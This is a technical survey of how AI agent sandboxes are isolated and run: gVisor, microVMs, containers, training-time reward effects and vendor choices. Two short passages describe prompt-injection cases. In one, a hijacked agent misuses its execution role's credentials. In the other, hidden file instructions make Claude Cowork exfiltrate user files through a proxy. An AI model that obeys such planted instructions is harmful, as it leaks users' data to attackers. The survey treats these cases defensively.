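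The same study ran a memory-intensive program for 80 minutes and added another busy sandbox every ten minutes until there were seven. Under gVisor, the program slowed down as sandboxes were added, because they were all competing for the host kernel's memory allocator. Ordinary processes and plain containers slowed down too. The program did not slow down under Firecracker, because the guest had already obtained its memory from the host and kept reusing it. Keeping that memory makes a microVM's speed steadier but reduces the number of microVMs that fit on a machine.

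### Ballooning and shared file caches

Ballooning lets the host recover memory from a running virtual machine. In its original form, a driver inside the guest claims memory so that the guest's programs cannot use it, and the host takes that memory back. DeepSeek uses a newer feature of the balloon device, in which the guest regularly reports its free memory and the host reclaims it. A separate Linux tool frees more memory to report by discarding cached file data that nothing has touched for some time.

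Huang and colleagues tested this on Firecracker with a real training workload. Average memory use over the run fell by 21.2%, but peak use stayed about the same. That limits the benefit, because a host needs enough memory to cover its peak.

Sharing the file cache reduced peak memory use more, by 40.2%, because virtio-pmem lets all the microVMs on a machine read a file from one copy in the host's memory. Peak processor load rose from 26.5% to 41.4%, which the researchers partly attribute to slower access when data is not yet in memory. Each guest must also set aside memory equal to 1/64 of the shared area's size to keep track of it. A 128 GB disk image would use 2 GB in every guest, so DeepSeek shares only read-only image layers and uses ballooning for the larger writable disks.

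Firecracker's security advice is to avoid sharing files between tenants, because one tenant may be able to tell from the timing of reads which files another has used. A company that runs only its own training jobs can reasonably accept that risk. A public service would have to give up some of the 40% saving or share files only among the same customer's sandboxes.

### Oversubscription

An agent's sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model. In two groups of Amazon's training runs, waiting took up 74–91% of the time. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Operators can therefore oversubscribe a machine by promising its sandboxes more resources in total than it has. Agache and colleagues report ratios as high as 10 in production on Lambda, and over 20 in tests.

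Processor time is easier to oversubscribe than memory. An idle sandbox uses almost no processor time, so another can take it at once, but it still holds its memory. Agache and colleagues put memory at roughly 40% of a typical server's purchase cost, and conclude that an idle sandbox should cost about 40% as much as a busy one.

Oversubscription works best when sandboxes run unrelated workloads. They are unlikely to all be busy at once, so a server can run closer to its average load. It works less well for training, where a single DeepSeek job may request 32,000 sandboxes that all install and prepare their software at about the same time.

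Capacity depends far more on whether operators reserve everything a sandbox requests than on the few megabytes its monitor uses. Amazon's training service does reserve everything, normally 2 virtual processors and 8 GB per sandbox. One type of its servers has enough processors for 46 such sandboxes but only enough memory for 21, even though a sample of the service's sandboxes used 1.9% of their requested memory on average. DeepSeek oversubscribes and has run 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on one machine. Its machines have about 1.6 TB of memory each, or about 2 GB per microVM and 0.5 GB per container. DeepSeek uses the two kinds of sandbox for different work, so the fourfold gap doesn't measure the overhead of a guest kernel.

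The risk is that too many sandboxes become busy at once. DeepSeek's machines stop accepting new sandboxes when they run short of capacity. For tasks with a time limit, such as playing a game, the company also keeps lower-priority work off the other hardware thread of the same processor core. Interference between the two threads had made these tasks 45.2% slower, and keeping that work off the other thread reduced the slowdown to 17.3%. Public services that follow Firecracker's advice turn the second thread off, which avoids the interference but gives up some capacity.

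### Loading images and attaching networks

The largest delay in the start-up table comes mainly from fetching the container image, not from gVisor or microVMs. Yan and colleagues found that creating a container took 17.4 seconds when the machine had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds when it did not. Their images ranged from 1.3 to 8.4 GB.

Most of that data is never used. In DeepSeek's samples, programs read between 4.2% and 13.3% of their image, depending on the programming language. The company therefore starts the sandbox immediately and fetches each part of the image when a program needs it. Huang and colleagues compared this with downloading whole images in a test of 8,192 containers on ten machines. With on-demand fetching, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, the same as when every image was already on the machines. With whole-image downloads, they took over an hour. A team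 whose sandboxes start slowly will usually gain more from fixing its image loading than from switching between gVisor and Firecracker.

Network set-up adds a smaller but less predictable delay. Every sandbox needs an address, and a machine can run out of ready ones when many sandboxes start on it at once. Yan and colleagues created 1,000 sandboxes under Kubernetes' default placement, which put as many as 65 on a single machine. A quarter of them failed to get an address at the first attempt, and the slowest 1% took at least 57 seconds to become ready. Spreading the sandboxes out eliminated the failures and reduced that time to 8 seconds. The researchers ran each arrangement only once.

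The software that carries commands into the sandbox can also add more delay than the boundary itself. Yan and colleagues sent a command that does nothing to three container-based systems. The median round trip took 2 ms in their own system, 14 ms in another and 204 ms in the third. The difference between the fastest and the slowest recurs with every command an agent sends, and is about what gVisor would add to 100,000 system calls at 2 microseconds each.

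### Why chat products and training jobs weigh these costs differently

In a chat product, if the sandbox takes three seconds to start after the model has written the chart program, the user waits three seconds longer for the answer. The harness can avoid some of this delay by starting the sandbox while the model is still writing, or by taking one from a warm pool. These programs are usually short, so importing libraries can take longer than the calculation itself.

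Sivaraman and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions with and without saved copies that already had common packages in memory. On a set of short questions about spreadsheets, the saved copies made the whole run 13 times faster. On two sets of longer data-analysis tasks, they made it only 1.2 times faster, because running the agent's code took most of the time.

A training job runs thousands of attempts in parallel, and the operator cares about how many finish per hour and what they cost. One slow sandbox does little harm while others keep the graphics processors supplied with finished attempts. Yan and colleagues traced what their training runs were waiting for. Getting a sandbox for the agent took at most 0.9% of the time, and getting a fresh one for grading took 4.5–6.8%. They estimated that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the graphics processors. So a boundary that doubled the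 cost of the sandboxes would add at most about 4% to the processor bill, provided it did not leave the graphics processors idle.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another system for training coding agents, reports that sandbox set-up takes little time on average but that its slowest cases are very slow. Some training methods need a whole group of attempts before they can update the model, so one slow sandbox can delay the entire group. For training, the slowest 1% of starts is therefore a more useful measure than the median.

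Amazon's warm pool shows that a faster start can make little difference to training time. Yan and colleagues compared three pairs of training runs, each with one run using the pool and one without it. The runs with the pool reached the 24th training step 9.4% sooner, but in two of the pairs most of the lead came from the first step, where the lead was far larger than the time saved on grading. Over the remaining steps, the pool's average effect was somewhere between 38 seconds saved and 21 seconds lost per step. Amazon left the pool off by default.

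## What each boundary costs in compatibility, hardware and maintenance

Faster sandboxes made little difference to Amazon's training runs, but a sandbox that breaks a correct program harms training, because the grader then marks a right answer wrong. gVisor is more likely than a microVM to break programs, because they sometimes depend on details of Linux that gVisor reproduces slightly wrong. But a microVM needs processor features that many rented machines don't offer, and it gives the operator another kernel to maintain.

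### Tencent's comparison of gVisor and runc

The Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, its engineers Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether software behaves the same in gVisor as on ordinary Linux. They ran each of 74,379 test cases from ten coding datasets under both runc and runsc. A typical case is a real software project with its tests.

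Running each case under both runc and gVisor matters because about 13% failed under runc too, for reasons such as unreliable tests and missing libraries. Someone who had run only gVisor could have blamed it for all of those failures.

Tencent's system collected the logs and exit status of every run, discarded differences caused by the environment or random output, and passed on the cases that failed only under gVisor. AI coding agents then compared the logs with the source code of the project, gVisor and Linux, and wrote a report on the likely cause. The agents analysed thousands of cases, and the engineers reviewed more than 100 of them in depth. More than ten of the resulting fixes are now part of gVisor.

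| Dataset | Cases | Passed under runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes | gVisor's lead over runc after fixes (cases, approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% | −23 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% | +94 |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% | −65 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% | +37 |
| SWE-bench, cases outside Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% | 0 |
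| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% | +49 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% | +6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% | 0 |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% | −2 |
| Total | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% | +96 |

The percentages are Tencent's, and the last column follows from them. Tan and colleagues sort the differences that they examined into six kinds:

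| Cause | Does gVisor need changing? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in gVisor | Yes | `poll`, a call that waits for activity on files, changed data that it should have left alone |
| Missing system call or system file | Yes | gVisor lacked `copy_file_range`, which copies data between files |
| Clocks and timers | Sometimes | A program slept for a slightly different time than on Linux |
| A race that gVisor makes more likely | No | One part of a build deleted a directory while another was writing to it |
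| Environment or settings | No | The wrong Java version, or no access to the internet |
| Faulty test | No | A test passed only if another test had run before it |

Unusually high processor use in the test cluster exposed the `poll` mistake. Each agent's container ran tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open. A program that calls `poll` lists the events it is waiting for in one field, and Linux writes the result in another. gVisor wrote to both. As a result, libevent, the library through which tmux calls `poll`, failed to remove a closed file from its list. Every later `poll` returned at once with an error about that file, and tmux immediately called again. tmux used 96.6% of a processor core under gVisor and almost nothing under runc, until a fix brought its use under gVisor down to zero. A flaw like this can waste a core in every sandbox while all the tests still pass, so a team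 that switches to gVisor should compare processor use as well as test results.

An Android project's build often failed under gVisor because one command cleaned up old files and ran tests at the same time. The build also failed in five of seven runs under runc. The race condition was already in the build, and gVisor's slower system calls made it more likely to cause a failure. Splitting the command in two fixed the build under both runtimes.

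### How far the result can be trusted

Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing runc with gVisor barely reduces correctness. The figures support this for the average over these datasets after the fixes. SWE-smith cases make up 52% of the total and nearly always pass, which could have hidden problems in the other datasets. But the totals are still close without them, at 73.3% for runc and 73.6% for gVisor.

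The results varied considerably between datasets, though. On Multi-SWE-RL, gVisor still passed about 65 (3.3%) fewer cases than runc. On three other datasets it came out well ahead, probably because of unreliable tests and differences in timing, since gVisor can't be better than Linux at running Linux software. Those leads suggest that the 0.13-point lead in the total isn't meaningful.

One test in the study, from the website generator Jekyll, fails about a third of the time in any environment. If it runs once on each runtime, the results differ with probability $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{9}$, and half of those times gVisor is the one that passes. Over many such tests, these chance differences roughly cancel out, but the total can also hide genuine failures. A 96-case lead for gVisor could mean that 96 cases failed only under runc and none only under gVisor, or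 that 596 failed only under runc and 500 only under gVisor. Tan and colleagues publish pass rates but not how many cases passed on only one runtime. They retried cases from the main datasets to rule out chance failures, but don't say whether both runtimes got the same number of retries.

The engineers also measured the improvement on the same cases that had revealed the flaws. For a team with different software, the 1.6-point gap before the fixes may be the better guide, although that team would benefit from the fixes too. Failures tended to cluster in a few projects, so a team is likely to have either no trouble or a lot of trouble with one tool.

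All of this concerns work on ordinary processors. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who run gVisor in production and published on the gVisor project's site, point out that programs still get an error under gVisor if they need io_uring or userfaultfd, which lets a program handle its own page faults. The lack of io_uring is a small disadvantage compared with Docker, whose default filter also blocks it. Other gaps are closing. For example, gVisor can now run systemd, which manages background services on most Linux systems.

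Bhardwaj is more sceptical, saying that in his experience teams try containers or gVisor first and later find that their agents need a complete Linux machine. He gives no figures, and Tencent's results suggest that software testing needs one less often than he implies.

### How a false failure becomes a wrong reward

In training, the test result is often the reward, the score used to adjust the model. If correct code fails a test because of the sandbox, the training system can't distinguish that failure from one caused by incorrect code.

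Amazon's training method compares each attempt with others at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, six are correct, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average is 0.75, so each correct attempt is 0.25 above average and each wrong one is 0.75 below. If the sandbox makes one correct attempt fail, the average falls to 0.625, and that attempt is scored 0.625 below average, the same as the wrong ones. If the sandbox makes all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

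Occasional random failures slow learning, but a consistent failure is worse because the model learns a habit from it. Before Tencent's fix, code that depended on `copy_file_range` would have failed every time, so training could have steered the model away from a call that works on its users' machines.

Other settings can matter more than the choice of runtime. Yan and colleagues graded the 500 known-good solutions in SWE-bench Verified under several conditions. Fifteen got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access. On the same dataset, two solutions failed under gVisor before its fixes.

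Amazon checks each task before training by running the known solution, which has to pass, and an empty one, which has to fail. The check takes only 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task. A team can use it to find out whether gVisor breaks its tasks, but it won't catch failures that occur only when the model tries a different solution. Dropping the tasks that fail the check also changes what the model trains on.

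### Compatibility in a microVM, and with tools outside

Software in a microVM calls a real Linux kernel, so mistakes like the one in `poll` don't arise. A feature may still be missing if the operator trimmed the guest kernel to make it start faster. The operator can restore that feature by rebuilding the kernel, but if the Sentry lacks a feature, someone has to write it.

Both boundaries can interfere with tools that work from outside the sandbox. Kubernetes can normally forward a port on an administrator's machine straight to a pod. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* warns that this does not work with gVisor or Kata, and supplies a small router to carry the traffic. Amazon blocks outgoing connections with packet-filter rules installed inside each pod, but Yan and colleagues note that gVisor only partly supports that filter. A team that moves such rules to gVisor has to check that they still block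 the intended connections.

### Bare metal, nested virtualization and ordinary rented machines

gVisor's default platform runs on almost any rented Linux machine. Because KVM depends on the processor's virtualization hardware, a microVM needs either a physical server or a rented machine whose provider allows nested virtualization.

Tan and colleagues say that microVMs "must run on bare-metal hosts", meaning whole physical servers. This stopped being true on AWS two months before they published. InfoQ (2026) reports that nested virtualization on AWS used to require a bare-metal machine, and that many developers rented Macs because those were the cheapest. Akaike (2026), in *[Update] I tried nested virtualization which is now available*, dates the change to 12 February 2026.

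AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now lists ordinary machine types from two generations that support the feature at no extra cost. Google Cloud offers it too. In a counterexample from Tencent itself, Yan and colleagues ran CubeSandbox, the microVM system from the company's cloud division, on 42 rented machines with nested virtualization.

The statement still holds for some hardware. Neither provider supports nesting on Arm machines, and Google excludes most of its AMD machines. A team that has standardised on Arm to save money would have to rent different machines for its microVMs.

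Nesting also makes microVMs slower because it adds switches of control, as *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains. On a physical server, a guest that needs its virtual disk hands control straight to the team's own KVM. On a rented machine, control goes through the provider's hypervisor (the software that runs its virtual machines) on the way to the team's KVM and again on the way back, which adds two switches to every round trip. When a guest touches memory that the host has not yet supplied, nesting adds four switches.

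The penalty therefore depends on how often a program leaves the guest. Google warns of a performance loss of 10% or more for computation, and possibly more for disk and network work. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which nesting cut the throughput of disk- and network-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3 and made containers take 114% longer to start. These are bad cases, cited in a paper that proposes an alternative. If Firecracker's 125 ms start time grew by 114%, it would be about 270 ms, and the added delay would affect few agents. The lost throughput matters more for agents that build large projects.

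AWS recommends that customers with demanding workloads consider bare metal. Akaike found even the smallest bare-metal machines expensive, but a company that can fill a whole server with sandboxes pays for little unused capacity. Nesting or gVisor makes more sense for a company with a few dozen sandboxes, because much of a bare-metal server would sit unused.

### Access to graphics processors

Programs use an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) through NVIDIA's driver, a large piece of kernel-mode code. How a GPU affects a sandbox depends mostly on which kernel the driver runs in.

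gVisor leaves the driver in the host kernel and adds a proxy, nvproxy, to the Sentry. A program sends its requests to what looks like the GPU's device file. The Sentry checks whether it knows the type of request, translates any addresses and file descriptors in it, and makes the corresponding call to the real driver. This is an exception to the Sentry's usual practice of handling calls itself, and a flaw in the driver code behind a permitted request could give an attacker the host.

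The proxy depends on the exact layout of each request, which can change between driver versions. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on controlling coding agents, says nvproxy is experimental and lags behind new drivers. Tan and colleagues do list GPU support among gVisor's advantages over microVMs, but they didn't test it.

A virtual machine can instead get a whole GPU to itself through passthrough. The driver then runs in the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits it controls only the guest. The host still runs the code that assigns the GPU and relies on the hardware to stop the GPU from reading or writing other tenants' memory. The GPU can also hold data from its last user, so the operator has to reset it between tenants.

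Firecracker doesn't support GPUs, so a team would need Cloud Hypervisor or QEMU, and would take on more host code in return.

Passthrough wastes GPU capacity when agents use it, because a sandbox keeps the whole GPU even while it waits for the model, which is most of the time. Bhardwaj says that some GPUs can appear as several separate devices if the hardware and the maker's driver both support it. The maker's software on the host usually helps divide the card, so it becomes part of the boundary again. Consumer cards often can't be divided this way. *Steerability via constraints* describes a sandbox on a laptop with a GPU that cannot be divided, so the sandbox's designers give the agent direct access to the device. They accept that they could not contain an attack on the driver.

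| Arrangement | Where the GPU driver runs | Host code within an attacker's reach | Sandboxes per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Host kernel | The driver | Several |
| gVisor with nvproxy | Host kernel | The parts of the driver behind permitted requests | Several |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Guest kernel | Code that assigns the device | One |
| Virtual machine with part of a GPU | Guest kernel, usually with a second driver on the host | Code that assigns the device and divides the card | Several |

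DeepSeek runs its short GPU tasks in containers that it starts in advance. Huang and colleagues describe a shared mode, where several containers use one GPU, and an exclusive mode for tasks that measure performance. Any of the container arrangements may also need NVIDIA's container toolkit, which has had flaws of its own.

### Keeping every layer patched

All three designs need an up-to-date host kernel, and replacing it normally requires restarting the machine, so every sandbox on it must be stopped or moved. Operators must also update gVisor if they use it, or the monitor and guest kernel if they use microVMs. These layers are easier to update than the host kernel because new sandboxes can start on the new version while existing ones finish on the old one.

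A KVM fix is usually more urgent than a guest kernel fix, because a KVM flaw can give an attacker access to the host. Guest kernel fixes still matter when several containers share that kernel, and the guest kernel also provides some of the protection against side channels.

gVisor's publication habits make waiting for advisories risky. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's developers released fixes between 165 and 458 days before the matching CVE entries appeared. They regard this as an improvement for operators, who get the fix long before the flaw has a public number. That is right for an operator who installs every release. One who updates only when a scanner reports a CVE could run a flawed version for more than a year, while the fix sits in public source code where an attacker can study it.

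With nested virtualization, AWS secures the physical host, and the customer is responsible for everything inside the rented machine, including its KVM and the guests. Apart from the hardware, the customer's maintenance work is therefore about the same as on bare metal.

A sandbox's maximum lifetime limits how long an old version can stay in use. Lambda's limit is 12 hours, but an agent's task can take longer. Bhardwaj mentions one of his own runs that took about three days. If a patch is due during such a run, the operator must delay it, lose the work, or save the sandbox's state and continue elsewhere.

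### Monitoring and debugging from outside

An administrator of plain containers can see every process from the host and trace it with ordinary Linux tools. Under gVisor, those tools show the Sentry and the calls it makes to the host, but not the program's own system calls. To see those, the administrator has to turn on logging in runsc. The log comes from outside the program, so a hostile program can't change it without first taking over the Sentry.

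From the host, an operator can see a microVM's monitor process, disk blocks and packets. The operator can measure the processor time a guest uses and record which addresses it contacts, but can't see which file a program opened. That requires a monitoring program inside the guest, and an attacker with root there can switch it off or make it send false reports. A separate record of the commands the harness sends is useful with any boundary, though it doesn't cover the processes those commands start.

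When a program fails in the sandbox, Tencent's engineers first run the same command under runc. If it fails there too, they look at the tests and the environment. If it works under runc, they look for missing system calls or files, then compare traces of the two runs for subtler differences. This method also works for a microVM, but the ordinary machine used for comparison should run the same kernel version as the guest.

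### Saving and restoring a disk

A disk checkpoint saves a sandbox's files so that the operator can recreate them on another machine. An agent can then continue after a failure or a host update, and a harness can return to an earlier state and try a different solution.

Bhardwaj describes a way to checkpoint a microVM's disk without copying all of it, which would be slow. The writable disk at first shares all its blocks with a base image. If the base has blocks containing A, B and C, and the agent changes B to B2, the file system stores B2 in a new block and keeps sharing the other two. The checkpoint then needs only the changed block. To restore it, the system applies the saved changes to the base image in order and starts a new microVM from the result.

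The guest kernel may still hold recent writes in memory, so the harness should have it flush them to disk before a checkpoint. Bhardwaj's design lets the save command return before the upload finishes. If the machine fails during the upload, the harness has a snapshot number but no complete snapshot, so it needs a way to check whether the upload has finished.

Amazon's Sandman uses plain containers for grading. It records a baseline of the things that graders tend to change, such as installed packages, home directories and running processes, and puts those back instead of restoring a disk. This worked in all but 8 of 64,199 checks on SWE-bench Verified, but on SWE-Gym 23.7% of checks ended with a fresh container, often because tests had rebuilt parts of the software. The method can miss any change outside the baseline, whereas restoring a disk undoes every change to the files.

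### Memory snapshots and repeated random values

A disk checkpoint does not save running programs, so an agent that has loaded a large table into Python has to load it again after a restore. A memory snapshot also saves memory and the state of the processor and devices, so programs resume where they stopped. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent Sandbox*, a microVM service in public beta in April 2026, offers memory snapshots for putting idle sandboxes to sleep and for cloning them.

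A microVM snapshot contains any passwords that were in memory. Restoring it also brings back the old guest kernel, even if the operator has since installed a newer one, so the operator has to make new snapshots after each guest kernel update and delete the old ones.

Cloning microVMs from a snapshot can also make them produce identical random numbers. Computers usually generate random numbers with a formula that turns a hidden starting value into a sequence that looks random. A toy generator might multiply its current value by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. If the snapshot contains the value 7, every microVM restored from it will produce 6, then 1, then 8. Real generators are far more complicated, but the same state still gives the same output.

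Two customers' sandboxes could therefore create the same session token or encryption key. In training, attempts meant to explore different possibilities could make identical "random" choices. The guest kernel keeps mixing in unpredictable events, such as the timing of interrupts, so the copies' kernel generators eventually diverge, but values requested soon after the restore may match. Python's `random` module takes its seed from the kernel only once, so two copies can keep matching indefinitely. This happens under gVisor too, because the saved memory includes the program's generator.

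There are several remedies, and they work best together:

- The monitor can offer a virtual device called VMGenID, which gives the guest a new identifier after each restore. Recent Linux kernels respond by mixing it into their random number generator.
- The harness can restart programs after a restore, or tell them to take a new starting value, before it lets a user's code run. VMGenID does not do this for generators inside programs.
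- Programs can request passwords and keys from the kernel each time, as Python's `secrets` module does, instead of using a generator of their own.
- The operator can take the snapshot before any program has created keys or identifiers, and have each copy create its own afterwards.

Reseeding changes only future values. If a key was already in the snapshot's memory or on its disk, every copy has it, and the harness has to replace it in each one.

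## Which boundary agent products use, and why

Anthropic and Tencent run agents' code on gVisor, and ChatGPT appears to use it too, while AWS, E2B and Docker give each agent session a microVM. Some of these organisations explain their choice at length and others hardly at all. In *How we contain Claude across products*, the software developer Willison (2026) complains that few sandbox products are thoroughly documented, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. If an operator doesn't name its boundary, users can still look for traces of it from inside the sandbox, as they have with ChatGPT.

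### ChatGPT's sandbox, seen from inside

OpenAI pays outsiders who report security flaws, and the rules of that programme contain a clue about which boundary ChatGPT's code interpreter uses. Running Python in the interpreter doesn't count as a flaw, because that is its purpose. Anyone who claims to have escaped the sandbox must send the output of `uname -a`, a command that prints the kernel's version. According to the rules, the command prints kernel version 4.4.0 inside the sandbox, with a date in January 2016.

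gVisor reports version 4.4.0 whatever kernel the host runs, so the number doesn't mean that OpenAI uses a ten-year-old Linux, as some readers supposed. On its own it is weak evidence for gVisor, since a real Linux 4.4 kernel would report it too. OpenAI had this text in its rules in July 2024 and still had it in November 2025. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, quoted it in November 2024 and found it more useful than OpenAI's official documentation. But old text can stay on a page after the system behind it has changed.

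*Tearing into ChatGPT's container environment*, a blog post by pncnmnp (8 June 2026), provides much better evidence. Using a paid ChatGPT Plus account, the blogger asked ChatGPT to run `dmesg`. The output began with "Starting gVisor..." and continued with the joke messages that the Sentry generates.

The blogger then looked at `/proc/cpuinfo`, the file in which Linux describes the processor. It listed the model name as "unknown" and the cache as 8,192 KB, and it placed all 56 cores on one chip. gVisor's source code sets the same values, and according to a comment there, its developers picked the cache size because it seemed reasonable. A language model could have invented the `dmesg` output if the jokes were in its training data. It is much less likely to have also invented the processor details, especially since two requests a few hours apart showed two different Intel processors, as expected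 from a fleet of mixed machines.

The processor data also included a flag that normally means the system is running in a virtual machine. pncnmnp suggests that OpenAI runs gVisor inside cloud virtual machines. That is plausible, but the flag can't show whether each user gets a separate virtual machine or hundreds of users share one.

ChatGPT Plus almost certainly ran code on gVisor in early June 2026, and OpenAI's rules make it likely that the code interpreter already did in July 2024. This evidence doesn't cover OpenAI's coding agent Codex, its services for developers or its training systems. It also can't show the details that determine how well gVisor protects the host, such as whether OpenAI uses host networking or how quickly it installs kernel fixes.

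### Hosted services that name their boundary

Anthropic is more open about the boundary it uses. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (dated 25 May 2026 by Callahan, writing for the trade site Forkast) states that its chat product claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on isolated servers. The container's files last for one session. This setup is meant to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers separate from each other.

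Anthropic trusts gVisor and seccomp because well-resourced attackers have been testing them since long before AI agents existed. Its engineers could therefore concentrate their review on the newer software they had written around these tools. Anthropic doesn't sell gVisor, so its endorsement carries somewhat more weight than one from Google, which created it. However, Anthropic gives no measured comparison with microVMs, and its explanation covers only claude.ai, not the separate code execution tool it offers developers.

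Google uses gVisor in Agent Sandbox for GKE, its managed Kubernetes service. Google's *Deploying Secure AI Agents on GKE* explains that ordinary container isolation is often insufficient for agents. That is a reason to avoid a plain container, but it would also justify using a microVM. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* describes other agent sandboxes in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Forkast describes a lighter kind in Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers without managing servers. Google's choice of gVisor for GKE doesn't establish which boundary either of these uses.

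Amazon sells AgentCore, a set of services for running agents. According to AWS's *Session management*, each session of AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs in a dedicated microVM. A session lasts 15 minutes by default and eight hours at most. AWS then shuts down the microVM and clears its memory, and says this eliminates "any risk" of data leaking between sessions. Clearing memory stops the next session from reading what the last one left behind, but it doesn't protect against a flaw like Januscape, which an attacker could use while other sessions are still running on the same host.

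AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* is more useful to a buyer because it lists what the microVM doesn't do. The service separates sessions, but it doesn't check which user a session belongs to. If a customer's software mistakenly sends two users' requests to the same session, both users share one microVM. Code in the microVM can also obtain the credentials of the agent's execution role, the set of AWS permissions the agent runs with. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection could use those credentials without escaping the microVM, so the customer has to keep the role's permissions narrow.

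AgentCore no longer always uses a microVM. InfoQ (2026) reports that since August AWS has also offered "runtime instances", on which several agents can work in one shared directory. AWS suggests that an agent in a microVM can coordinate the work and send long jobs to these instances. The description of the Code Interpreter doesn't name its virtual machine monitor. AWS does name Firecracker as the monitor for Lambda MicroVMs, a service introduced in June 2026. AWS says users of that service don't share a kernel.

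Microsoft's equivalent is dynamic sessions in Azure Container Apps. *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* says that Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualization software, isolates each session, and recommends the sessions for code written by a language model or an end user. Microsoft's *Public preview* (2024) gives the reason as "hostile multi-tenancy", meaning that customers who might attack each other share machines. Chu's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* (2024) adds that Microsoft's assistant Copilot uses the service. Hyper-V is separate software from KVM, so flaws in KVM don't automatically affect it, but a buyer has to follow Hyper-V's own security record.

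E2B says it runs each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM. It explains why in a post about Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could let code in one container affect every other tenant on the host. E2B argues that because each sandbox has its own kernel, an attacker would still need to escape from Firecracker. That is roughly right, though the PwnEscape breakout needed no flaw in Firecracker itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov independently found Firecracker running when they tested the self-hosted version of E2B, but E2B may configure its hosted service differently.

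### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

An organisation that already runs Kubernetes can build something similar with Agent Sandbox, which Google released as open source. It adds a Kubernetes object type for long-lived agent environments, and creates and manages those environments. Google's GKE offers extras such as warm pools, which according to Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes* cut the waiting time to less than a second.

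Isolation is a separate decision. The project's guide, Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, adds one line to the sandbox's description:

`runtimeClassName: gvisor`

To use Kata Containers, the operator names a Kata runtime there instead. If that line is missing, Kubernetes starts the sandbox on the cluster's default runtime, which is normally runc. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses Agent Sandbox while running its agents in plain containers.

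The guide recommends gVisor where the machines lack hardware virtualization, and Kata where the operator wants a separate kernel for each sandbox. It also says an attacker who exploits a container escape reaches gVisor's kernel, not the host, though the Gofer flaw of September 2026 was an exception.

A small operator can use gVisor without Kubernetes. 21st.dev, which runs the coding agent Claude Code in hosted sessions, starts Docker containers with gVisor's runtime, runsc, because it doesn't want to rely on the standard container boundary alone.

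### Products that run on the user's own computer

Anthropic and Docker use three different boundaries to protect a user's files and passwords from an agent on the same computer.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a process-level sandbox built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and can write within the project's directory, but they have no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says the aim was to make users safer while asking them for permission less often.

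Claude Code originally asked for permission before every write, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. It also suits a coding agent, which is of limited use without the developer's files and tools.

This sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude runs but, according to Anthropic's documentation, not the built-in tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) or MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to other software). To put all of these behind one boundary, a user can run all of Claude Code in the same kind of sandbox or in a container. Anthropic supplies a ready-made container so that developers can let the agent work without approving each action.

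Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Most Cowork users aren't programmers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine uses the virtualization software built into macOS or Windows, has its own Linux kernel, and can reach only the folders the user selects. At first, the agent's control program also ran inside the virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, the user had no working agent to ask for help, so Anthropic moved the control program out and kept only code execution inside.

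Cowork later had a serious leak that didn't involve breaking out of its virtual machine. Anthropic's proxy limited which internet addresses the agent could contact. It had to allow Anthropic's own service, but it didn't check whose account there was receiving the data. Hidden instructions in a file could therefore make the agent send the user's files to an attacker's account. The proxy now rejects any account other than the user's own. Anthropic says that gVisor, seccomp and the virtualization software have all been dependable, and that the proxy was the part that failed.

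Docker also picked virtual machines. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) argues that coding agents need to build and run their own containers, and that doing this inside a plain container takes privileges that undermine its isolation. Docker Sandboxes therefore give each agent a microVM with its own copy of Docker inside.

That is a good argument against plain containers but a weaker one against gVisor, which can run Docker inside a sandbox without giving it any privileges on the host. Docker's post compares microVMs with conventional virtual machines, containers, no sandbox at all, and systems that run only WebAssembly or JavaScript, but not with gVisor. An objection in another post on Docker's site is that gVisor supports only Linux. This matters a great deal for Docker because many developers use macOS or Windows.

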